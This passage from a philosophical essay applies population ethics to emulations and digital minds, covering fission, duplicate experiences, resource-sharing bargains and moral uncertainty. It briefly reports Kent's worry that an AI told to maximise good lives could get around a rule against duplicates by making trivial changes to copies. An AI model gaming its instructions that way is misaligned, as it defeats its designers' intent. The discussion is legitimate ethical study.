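The remaining option is to treat neither Lefty nor Righty as extra and count both in full. This respects Anna's interests, but it raises the problems that person-affecting views were supposed to avoid. Suppose everyone is at the start of a wonderful life worth 100 units, and we can immediately split each person into 101 people whose lives are barely worth living, at one unit each. The split raises the total for every original person from 100 to 101, so on this view we should do it. Thornley calls this Repugnant Fission. By the same reasoning, we may have to create a happy copy of one person instead of relieving another person's suffering.

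It also means that huge sacrifices for the distant future are required again. Thornley imagines people who split every 70 years, a little like amoebas, so that everyone who lives in the next billion years is a continuation of someone alive now. If humanity survives, there will be 10^17 wonderful 70-year stretches of life. The eight billion people alive today could make their own lives barely worth living in exchange for a tiny increase in the chance of that future. Thornley puts the break-even increase at eight in ten million, though dividing eight billion by 10^17 gives eight in a hundred million. With either figure, the view requires almost as much sacrifice as total utilitarianism does.

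### An em who copies herself a million times

Surgeons can't divide Anna, but an em could face her choice every day. Suppose an em lawyer has 50 units of welfare ahead of her, but could instead become a million ems with one unit each. Her decision depends heavily on how we count the copies.

| How the copies count | Value if she stays single | Value if she copies |
|---|---|---|
| All are extra | 50 | 0 |
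| One continues her and the rest are extra | 50 | 1 |
| Each counts for a millionth | 50 | 1 |
| All count in full | 50 | 1,000,000 |

The last row could reverse the person-affecting verdict on the em world. Hanson expects most em workers to be copies of about 1,000 people. If those people are alive today and every copy counts as a continuation of its original, the 20 trillion good years of em life in the worked example belong to existing people. The simplest person-affecting view then ranks the futures as the total view does. About 1,000 people would receive an average of 20 billion good years each, while nearly everyone else died, in the future where biological humans die out within a year.

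A defender of person-affecting views could blame this on adding up welfare, or on the demand that we always do what is best. Thornley agrees that changing these rules would avoid some of the trouble. But a total utilitarian could make the same changes with the same benefit, so those views would have no advantage left.

Another reply is that splitting people is less repugnant than creating strangers, because the original people benefit. Thornley grants that they do, but he thinks this makes splitting only slightly less repugnant. If we make a happy copy of one person instead of helping someone else who is suffering, the sufferer gets nothing from the copy's happiness. Repugnant Fission is also worse in one way than the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion, because everyone living a drab life after the split is continuous with somebody who would otherwise have had a wonderful one.

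Anna might also have a fixed amount of concern for her future, which she divides among her successors. This would stop a million mediocre copies from outweighing one good life, but it goes wrong when lives are bad. Suppose Lefty alone would have a life at −100. Anna can add Righty at −10, but that lowers Lefty to −180. The average improves from −100 to −95, even though Lefty's suffering nearly doubles and a second person now suffers.

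Parfit's own view may offer a better reply. He thought division was about as good as ordinary survival, which implies that a second good continuation adds little. A person-affecting thinker could say that an existing person needs only one good future, and that extra happy copies don't make her much better off. The lawyer would then have no reason to trade one good life for a million poor ones. The view would still need to count the suffering of every miserable copy, as the asymmetry requires for other new people.

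Counting only Anna's best continuation also has a drawback. Split B then scores 100 and Split C scores 70, so we should prefer B. Righty's gain of 50 units doesn't count, although Righty is as much a person as Lefty and has the same claim to be Anna. On balance, Thornley's argument seems strong against any version that sums the welfare of existing people, but it is less decisive against someone who wants each of today's people to have a decent future and doesn't care how many copies of them share it.

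### Does an identical life count twice?

Total utilitarians don't need to know whether an upload is the same person as the original. Copies whose experiences diverge are easy to count. If a thousand copies of a plumber spend an afternoon in a thousand different houses, each has its own experiences. Counting is harder when an upload runs on two computers that go through exactly the same steps. There might be two experiences, or only one with two physical bases.

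In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two identical brains have two experiences, not one. If they shared a single experience, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and there would be no objection to doing it. But torture doesn't become harmless because an exact duplicate of the victim's brain exists somewhere else. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere. If duplicates added nothing, we could then never cause any pain or pleasure, because all of it would already exist. It could also turn out that a person's brain produced experience for only two minutes, while it happened to be in states found nowhere else.

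Bostrom uses a thought experiment to locate the point at which one stream of experience becomes two. A computer made of copper wires runs an em in a virtual world. An engineer slices every wire and component lengthwise, inserts a sheet of insulation, and then moves the two halves far apart. Before the insulation goes in, current can flow around a blockage in one half by crossing into the other. Afterward, the halves could process different inputs independently. Bostrom thinks the second stream begins when the insulation goes in, and that moving the halves apart adds nothing. Insulating only some of the parts could duplicate part of the experience. *Quantity of experience* concludes that there can even be a fractional number of identical experiences if components work only some of the time.

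On this account, an em's owner could double its welfare by adding insulation, without changing anything the em said or did. A total utilitarian would have reason to divide the circuits as finely as the hardware allowed. This sounds absurd, but so does the idea that a second torture victim makes things no worse, so neither intuition settles the matter.

Kent tests the opposite intuition with happy lives. Alice is 21 and terminally ill, and so are many other equally admirable people, but there is time to scan their intact brains. Programmers can run Alice's future life a thousand times, or run one life each for a thousand patients. Every life is good and takes place in a sealed virtual world that affects nobody outside, and each run of Alice's life is identical. Kent sees no reason to care whether the runs happen at the same time or one after another. But if every run counts in full, a thousand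 Alices are worth as much as a thousand different people, and they would probably cost less because they need only one scan.

Kent finds this hard to accept. He distinguishes "replication futility", the view that repeating Alice's life adds nothing, from "replication inferiority", the view that it adds less than a new person's life would. If someone promised him another year of life, he suspects he would feel little extra gratitude for a further promise to repeat that year exactly. He also thinks it may be unfair to give Alice a thousand lives and everyone else none.

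The size of the discount matters a great deal. If each run is worth half as much as the one before, a billion runs of Alice are worth less than two separate lives. If the second run is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much as the first, and so on, they are worth about 21 lives.

Small differences between copies can't restore the full value. If a second identical life adds almost nothing, it would be strange for it to become fully valuable because one patch of color looked slightly different for a moment. Kent points out that an AI told to maximize the number of good lives might find the one that takes the fewest resources to run and run it everywhere. If its designers told it that exact duplicates don't count, it could get around the rule by making trivial changes to each copy. The designers would need to define how similar two lives can be before the second loses value,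 and people could misuse such a definition to belittle groups whose lives looked alike to outsiders. Kent strongly urges caution and suggests treating any two people alive today as too different for the discount to apply.

Bostrom's argument about an infinite universe is a serious problem for replication futility, since every good life might already exist somewhere. Pain is another problem, because a billion identical Alices in agony seem far worse than one, even to someone who thinks a billion happy ones are not much better. Perhaps the happy Alices lack variety, which many people value in addition to welfare. Someone who values both can count every Alice's happiness and still prefer a thousand different patients, though this is no longer pure total utilitarianism.

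In an em economy, the discount would apply mainly to short-lived spurs doing nearly the same task. Copies who spent 20 subjective years in different jobs, with different friends, would be much less alike.

### More happy selves, or a larger share of them?

Yudkowsky, in *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, starts from the same possibility of a universe so large that everyone exists somewhere. He also accepts an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which he constantly branches into vast numbers of future selves. He wants the largest possible proportion of them to be happy, but he doesn't feel that his life gets better as they multiply, and he has no wish to split faster.

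Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to populations. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 babies are born into happy regions of the universe, and those regions could have ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life. This would raise the happy share from 99.9% to about 99.99%. Yudkowsky would refuse, because the babies would exist somewhere anyway and the change would mostly give them worse lives. On this view, an em has little reason to copy herself, and society has little reason to fill the world with ems.

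Yudkowsky admits he is confused about the underlying questions. His readers pointed out that if our choices can't change whether any possible mind exists, it is unclear how they could change what proportion of someone's future selves are happy. He replied that we might change how much of each future exists, but said this didn't make much sense to him either.

Caring only about proportions also has some of the faults of the average view. If an em has nine happy copies and one miserable one, 90% of its selves are happy. With 990 happy copies and ten miserable ones, 99% are happy, but there is ten times as much misery. Deleting the miserable copies would also raise the proportion of happy ones. Yudkowsky rejects killing people to replace them with happier ones, arguing that it only shortens the lives of people who already exist.

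### Adding up people or moments

Total utilitarians can also go wrong by counting people when they should be counting experiences. Briggs and Nolan show this with the multiple-occupancy theory, defended by David Lewis, on which the people who will exist after a split already share one body before it. Suppose six friends are sharing a pie cut into six slices. One slice gives a person 32 units of pleasure, and each further slice gives half as much as the last, so a whole pie gives 63. One of the friends will split into 100 people next week. If 100 people already share her body, giving her the whole pie instead of one slice adds 31 units for each of them, or 3,100 in all, while the other five friends lose a total of 160. A total utilitarian who counts this way would have to give her the whole pie, even though nobody will remember it by the time she splits.

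Very long lives can cause the same problem without any splitting. Lewis imagined Methuselah living for 969 years and changing so much that after any 137 years nothing of his earlier character remains. If a person is a stretch of life with enough psychological connection from start to finish, every 137-year stretch is a different person, and infinitely many of them may overlap on his 300th birthday. An em who lived for many subjective centuries could have the same claim to a very large share of whatever is being divided.

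Briggs and Nolan suggest that a total utilitarian could add up the welfare of momentary stages of people instead. Only six stages are eating at the table, so the friends should share the pie equally. Thornley says the total view doesn't depend on where one life ends and another begins, but this is true only if we count stages.

A problem for this view is that the order of events in a life may matter. Many people think a life that rises from misery to contentment is better than one that declines from contentment to misery, even if the two lives contain equally good moments. A defender can deny that order matters, or say that how good a moment is depends partly on what comes before and after it.

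Adding up moments can still produce strange results. Briggs and Nolan also describe a doctor who has a patient with a week to live and a machine that splits people but leaves them in chronic pain. Each resulting person is slightly more than half as well off as the person who went in. If the patient's week is worth 100 units and each split leaves two people with 51% of the previous level, ten rounds produce 1,024 people with about 0.12 units each. This raises the total to about 122, so on this view the doctor should keep splitting. In Parfit's original Repugnant Conclusion, the extra people at least get lives they would not otherwise have had, but here everyone is arguably worse off than if the doctor had left the patient alone.

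### Rights for people who can split

Schwitzgebel argues in *Strange Intelligence* that replacing these sums with equal rights for every person also runs into trouble, because systems of individual rights need stable people who can be counted. He worries about "fission-fusion monsters", who can divide and merge whenever they like.

In an excerpt posted as *New in Draft*, an AI scientist called Shriya duplicates herself. The duplicate seems to deserve the same rights, and perhaps half of Shriya's money. Otherwise Shriya could create a copy who shared her hatred of housework and make the copy do all of it. But if duplicates can vote, a rich AI could make a million of them just before an election. A seven-year waiting period, like the ones many immigrants face before applying for citizenship, would only postpone the problem. Even if each AI could split only once a year, the population could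 double annually, growing a thousandfold in a decade.

These rules would be harder to design for ems. During a seven-year waiting period, an em running at a thousand times human speed would live through 7,000 subjective years, and Hanson's whole em era would end before the first copy could vote. But without a waiting period, the clan that copied itself fastest could outvote everyone else, including all biological humans.

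Schwitzgebel also suggests that death might come in degrees. If a duplicate dies the day after she is made, very little is lost, because her original still has almost everything she had. If she dies twenty years later, after raising a child, the loss may be close to that of an ordinary human death. By this measure, ending a spur after an hour is barely a death, which fits Hanson's prediction that ems will think of it as forgetting.

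But a copy may matter for reasons other than how much it differs from the original. Schwitzgebel imagines two duplicates who live apart for twenty years and still turn out almost exactly alike. When one of them dies, her husband loses the particular person he loved, and it would be little comfort that someone just like her was still alive.

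## Choosing a future when the three views disagree

People may have to decide what to do about ems before anyone settles which view is right. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would converge on a single moral view, even after long reflection with help from advanced AI. They put more hope in trade, which can often give people who want different things most of what they each want.

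### A ten-thousandth of everything

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the resources of a future with super-beneficiaries, minds that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do.

| Policy | Score on the total view | Score from an ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | Under 1% | 100% |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 100% | About zero |
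| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% | Over 90% |

The scores in the last row are their estimates. The "under 1%" follows from their example of 120 months of digital life for each month of human life.

On the total view, welfare rises in proportion to resources, so the human share reduces the total value by only about 0.01%. Humans still do well because the total is so large. In Bostrom's supercluster of 10^13 stars, 0.01% is a billion stars, or one for every eight people alive today.

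Shulman and Bostrom don't derive the 90%, which depends on how quickly people stop benefiting from extra wealth. Suppose each tenfold increase in wealth improves human lives by the same amount, and the future holds 10^20 times today's wealth. Humans would gain 20 such improvements if they got everything, and 16, or 80% as many, if they got a ten-thousandth. To reach 90% on this assumption, the future would have to hold 10^40 times today's wealth. But if human lives stop improving at a million times today's wealth, a ten-thousandth is as good as the whole. So the estimate is reasonable if human wants level off at some point, but otherwise optimistic.

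The split is especially attractive to people who don't know who will end up in control. On these scores, people who care only about humans should gamble on getting everything only if they are more than 90% sure of winning, and total utilitarians only if they are more than 99.99% sure. Shulman and Bostrom also recommend the split as a hedge against being wrong about morality. They would add measures to prevent the mass production of misery, even if these left humans somewhat worse off. Those measures should appeal to anyone who accepts the asymmetry.

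This assumes that a small share of a vast total can satisfy humans, while a total utilitarian can always use more. Forethought describes a similar deal, in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get all the other reachable galaxies. But it warns that very rich people may turn to wants that more resources can still satisfy. If so, a deal would be easier to make now than after everyone is rich.

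The deal also leaves total utilitarians to disagree about how to use the other 99.99%. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both value worship but believe in different deities, so they have less to offer each other than either could offer Claudia, who cares about the environment. A total utilitarian who wants to fill the galaxies with ems and one who wants to fill them with minds designed for bliss have the same problem, unless they can find a kind of mind that satisfies both.

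### Who would refuse

The rough humanist score in the worked example was the total number of good years of biological human life. The split scores 0.01% on that measure, because humans with all the resources could raise ten thousand times as many children. But few humanists want as many humans as possible. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and flourish could gladly accept a billion stars.

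Other humanists would reject the split no matter how large the human share was. Some want humanity to govern itself and shape the future, which it could hardly do as a tiny minority in someone else's civilization. Others object to ems existing at all, perhaps because they think copying people degrades them, and the split would give nearly everything to ems.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss another reason to refuse, which they connect with Nicholas Agar. Once super-beneficiaries exist, they might have such strong claims to scarce resources that humans would be obliged to hand over everything. Someone who expects this should oppose creating them. A promise that humans will keep 0.01% of resources won't reassure a person who thinks it would be wrong to hold the digital minds to it.

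Whether the human share is unfair to digital minds depends on how many of them there are. If eight billion humans live alongside ten trillion digital minds, 0.01% of resources gives each human only about an eighth of an equal share. Humans get more than an equal share only if there are more than about 80 trillion digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom defend such privileges by pointing out that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, including elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

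They also urge caution, since people have used similar arguments for special treatment to justify oppressing other groups. They note that whole brain emulations are very similar to us, so we can't justify treating them differently by saying that their minds are very different from ours. The argument that we owe more to members of our own communities doesn't help either, because an emulation who works in a local office may be closer to us than a human stranger on another continent.

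### Would the majority keep its word?

Digital minds would outnumber humans and think much faster, so humans could not enforce the bargain alone. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who are happy, want to uphold the bargain, and will design later generations to want the same.

Even a small chance that each generation of ems abandons the bargain could add up quickly. Suppose a generation lasts 300 subjective years, or about 110 days at a thousand times human speed, and each has a 1% chance of doing so. The bargain then has about a 94% chance of surviving a two-year em era, but only a 26% chance of lasting 40 years. Forethought is more hopeful about enforcement because it thinks superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable. It worries more that a few people might seize power before any bargain is made, which would leave most moral views without anyone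 to negotiate for them.

Another danger is that someone could threaten to run miserable ems unless people who care about suffering hand over their resources. If suffering counts a hundred times as much as happiness, and people use 1% of all resources to carry out such threats, the harm outweighs all the good from the other 99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats closely. Little public research on them exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

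Designing minds to keep a promise that benefits someone else also raises a moral question. Parents teach children to respect existing laws and customs, but many people would object if parents used genetic engineering to instill that respect. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences with digital minds. Programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default. They might also be able to add respect for humans without causing inner conflict, whereas an engineered child might feel crushing guilt or suppress part of herself.

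Neither reply works well for ems. An em has a default personality, that of the person who was scanned, and changing it would be much like altering an adult's brain without asking. The em also has a human psyche that could resent the change. Copying only people who already support the bargain would be less troubling, but it wouldn't prove the bargain fair, because people who would complain never get copied. Forethought raises a similar worry about digital minds designed to enjoy servitude and never complain, since their servitude might be bad even if they truly enjoy it.

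### Copying permits and shared votes

Even if ems meant well, ordinary welfare and voting rules could undo the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income. If ems kept multiplying, equal payments would fall below what a human needs to survive. If the money instead went wherever it did the most good, it would be spent on giving a digital mind another year of life before giving a human another day.

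Limits on copying would prevent this, but they would restrict a freedom most people think humans should have. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to imagine that anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. Societies would probably ration births or require parents to set aside enough money in advance for each child's needs. If we would accept these rules for humans with such a machine, we can accept them for ems.

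Such a deposit would stop Hanson's lawyer from making a copy that borrows to pay for its own brain and body. There would be fewer ems, but each would start with some security. But as Hanson warned, the rules would be hard to enforce, and a country that ignored them would grow faster than its neighbors.

Voting is harder still. If every em had a vote, ten trillion ems would outvote eight billion humans by 1,250 to one. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their vote with their copies. But if all the ems were copies of 1,000 people, under that rule they would share 1,000 votes, and humans would outvote them by eight million to one.

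Making copies share a vote also seems unfair once they have lived apart for decades. A majority of either humans or ems could do a lot of damage without meaning to. Forethought warns that majority rule lets people ban things they care little about but a minority values highly. A human majority might ban ems out of mild distaste, and an em majority might ban human childbearing as a waste of resources. One solution would be to require separate majorities of humans and ems for any change to property rights or copying limits.

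### Adding up value across theories

So far, the bargain has been between people who each hold a different view. But a single person may also be unsure which view is right. One way to decide is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. For each option, multiply its value on each view by your credence in that view (how likely you think it is to be true), and add up the results:

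Expected value = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + p₃V₃

In this example, again with invented numbers, the choice is between an unregulated em world and a managed one. The unregulated world is equally likely to become either em world from the earlier example, the one where humans keep their property or the one where they die out within a year. In the managed world, human property is safe, a quota limits the population to two trillion ems instead of ten trillion, and the quality of their years is 0.4 instead of 0.1. The scores are again in trillions of good years.

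| View | Unregulated | Managed |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 20.95 | 17.90 |
| Only people alive now count | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Only biological humans count | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| Expected value with equal credence in each | 7.50 | 7.00 |

Two of the three views favor the managed world by a factor of two, but the unregulated world ranks higher overall because the difference in value between the two worlds is larger on the total view. A credence of just over 20% in the total view is enough to produce this ranking if we split the rest equally between the other two views. If both em populations were a thousand times larger, a credence of about 1 in 5,000 would be enough.

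Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that in several kinds of choice, the total view comes to outweigh average and person-affecting views as the number of possible lives grows, however unlikely we think that view is. In one of their examples, people alive now accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century to settle 100,000 planets. On the total view, the benefit is 100 million times the loss to present people, so a credence of about one in 100 million in that view is enough to favor settlement.

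For someone unsure which view is right, this method would rule out the 99.99% compromise. On Bostrom's figures, the 0.01% of the supercluster's resources left for humans could support 10^34 digital lives at a time. Suppose that share would instead give each of today's eight billion people the welfare of a million extra good lives. Even then, a credence in the total view of less than one in a quintillion (10^18) would be enough for the method to require giving that share to digital minds too. Shulman and Bostrom recognize that some ways of handling moral uncertainty lead to this result, but they find it more plausible to set something aside for humans.

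The method doesn't always favor more ems. Greaves and Ord point out that the stakes also grow with the population on critical-level views, which subtract a fixed amount for each life. Equal credence in the total view and in a critical level of 20 has the same effect as a critical level of 10, so ems whose lives are worth 10 units would add no value. With a little more credence in the critical level of 20, adding trillions of them would look disastrous.

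The method also needs a common scale for different theories. Greaves and Ord compare four people with an average welfare of 50 to sixteen people with an average of 25. The first group is better by 25 units on the average view, and the second is better by 200 on the total view. With equal credence in each view, the second group ranks higher overall. But if we measured average welfare in millionths of a unit, the first group would rank higher. Greaves and Ord suggest that a natural way to compare the total view with person-affecting views is to give a benefit to someone already alive the same value on both, as the calculations above do. Scaling each view to have equal influence would make it much harder for the total view to dominate.

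Some readers will see these results as a reason to reject the method, and Greaves and Ord think that is reasonable. They concede that following the method can resemble handing your wallet to a mugger because there is a tiny chance he will deliver the astronomical reward he promises. But they think realistic cases are more like buying home insurance, because an honest inquirer should probably give the total view a credence of at least 1%.

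### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom proposed a different approach in 2006, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it in more detail. Each moral view has delegates in an imagined parliament, in proportion to your credence in that view. The delegates can suggest new options, trade votes and make deals before they decide. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large majority has reason to bargain with a small minority.

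If the total, person-affecting and humanist views each have a third of the seats, the managed em world beats the unregulated one by two to one. Making the em populations a thousand times larger doesn't change the vote, because a view gets no extra seats for having more at stake. In the earlier example, the em world that respects human property would also beat a world without ems by two to one, and would win unanimously against the em world without humans.

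The delegates might find an option better than the managed world. If they could keep human property safe without a quota, the outcome would score 21.9 trillion on the total view, more than either original option, and would be no worse than the managed world on the other two views. Someone maximizing expected value would also choose this option once it had been proposed. If humans were safe only with a quota, delegates for the total view might accept one near Earth in exchange for unlimited copying in distant galaxies.

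Suppose the only two views are the total view and the ordinary human one, and each scores the policies as in the first table. Both sets of delegates would then prefer the 99.99% compromise to taking their chances in the vote, as long as the total view has between about 10% and 99.99% of the seats. But maximizing expected value gives almost the same answer if every view's scores run from 0 to 100. So in this case, the parliament protects humans mostly by leaving out the total view's larger stakes, and the bargaining adds little.

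Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, replace the parliament with a market. Each view starts with a share of your resources equal to your credence in it, and its representatives trade only if both sides benefit. They choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains:

(V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂)

Here each d is the value, on one view, of the outcome without a deal. Multiplying one view's values by a thousand multiplies every product by a thousand, so the same deal still has the largest product.

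With equal credence in each of the three views, the person-affecting and humanist representatives would start with two-thirds of all resources, more than 6,000 times the human share in Shulman and Bostrom's split. The difference is so large because the market divides resources by how likely we think each view is to be true, while the 99.99% split is based on how little would satisfy humans. Even if these representatives had no use for most of their share, they would have no reason to give it up unless total utilitarians offered something in return, such as a stronger guarantee of human safety.

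When readers criticized his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view might be a "caucus" in the moral parliament. One critic thought the view too implausible to deserve such a long analysis. A parliament can reflect that opinion by giving the view very few seats, but the method doesn't determine how many seats the view should get.

Newberry and Ord admit that the parliament can also be inconsistent. With three equally likely views, it might prefer a first option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The outcome also depends on which decisions delegates make together. If they vote on copying this year and on space settlement ten years later, humanist delegates can't give up distant galaxies in exchange for stricter limits near Earth, even if every delegate would have welcomed the trade. Deciding everything at once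 would solve this, but nobody can foresee all the choices that an em economy would create.
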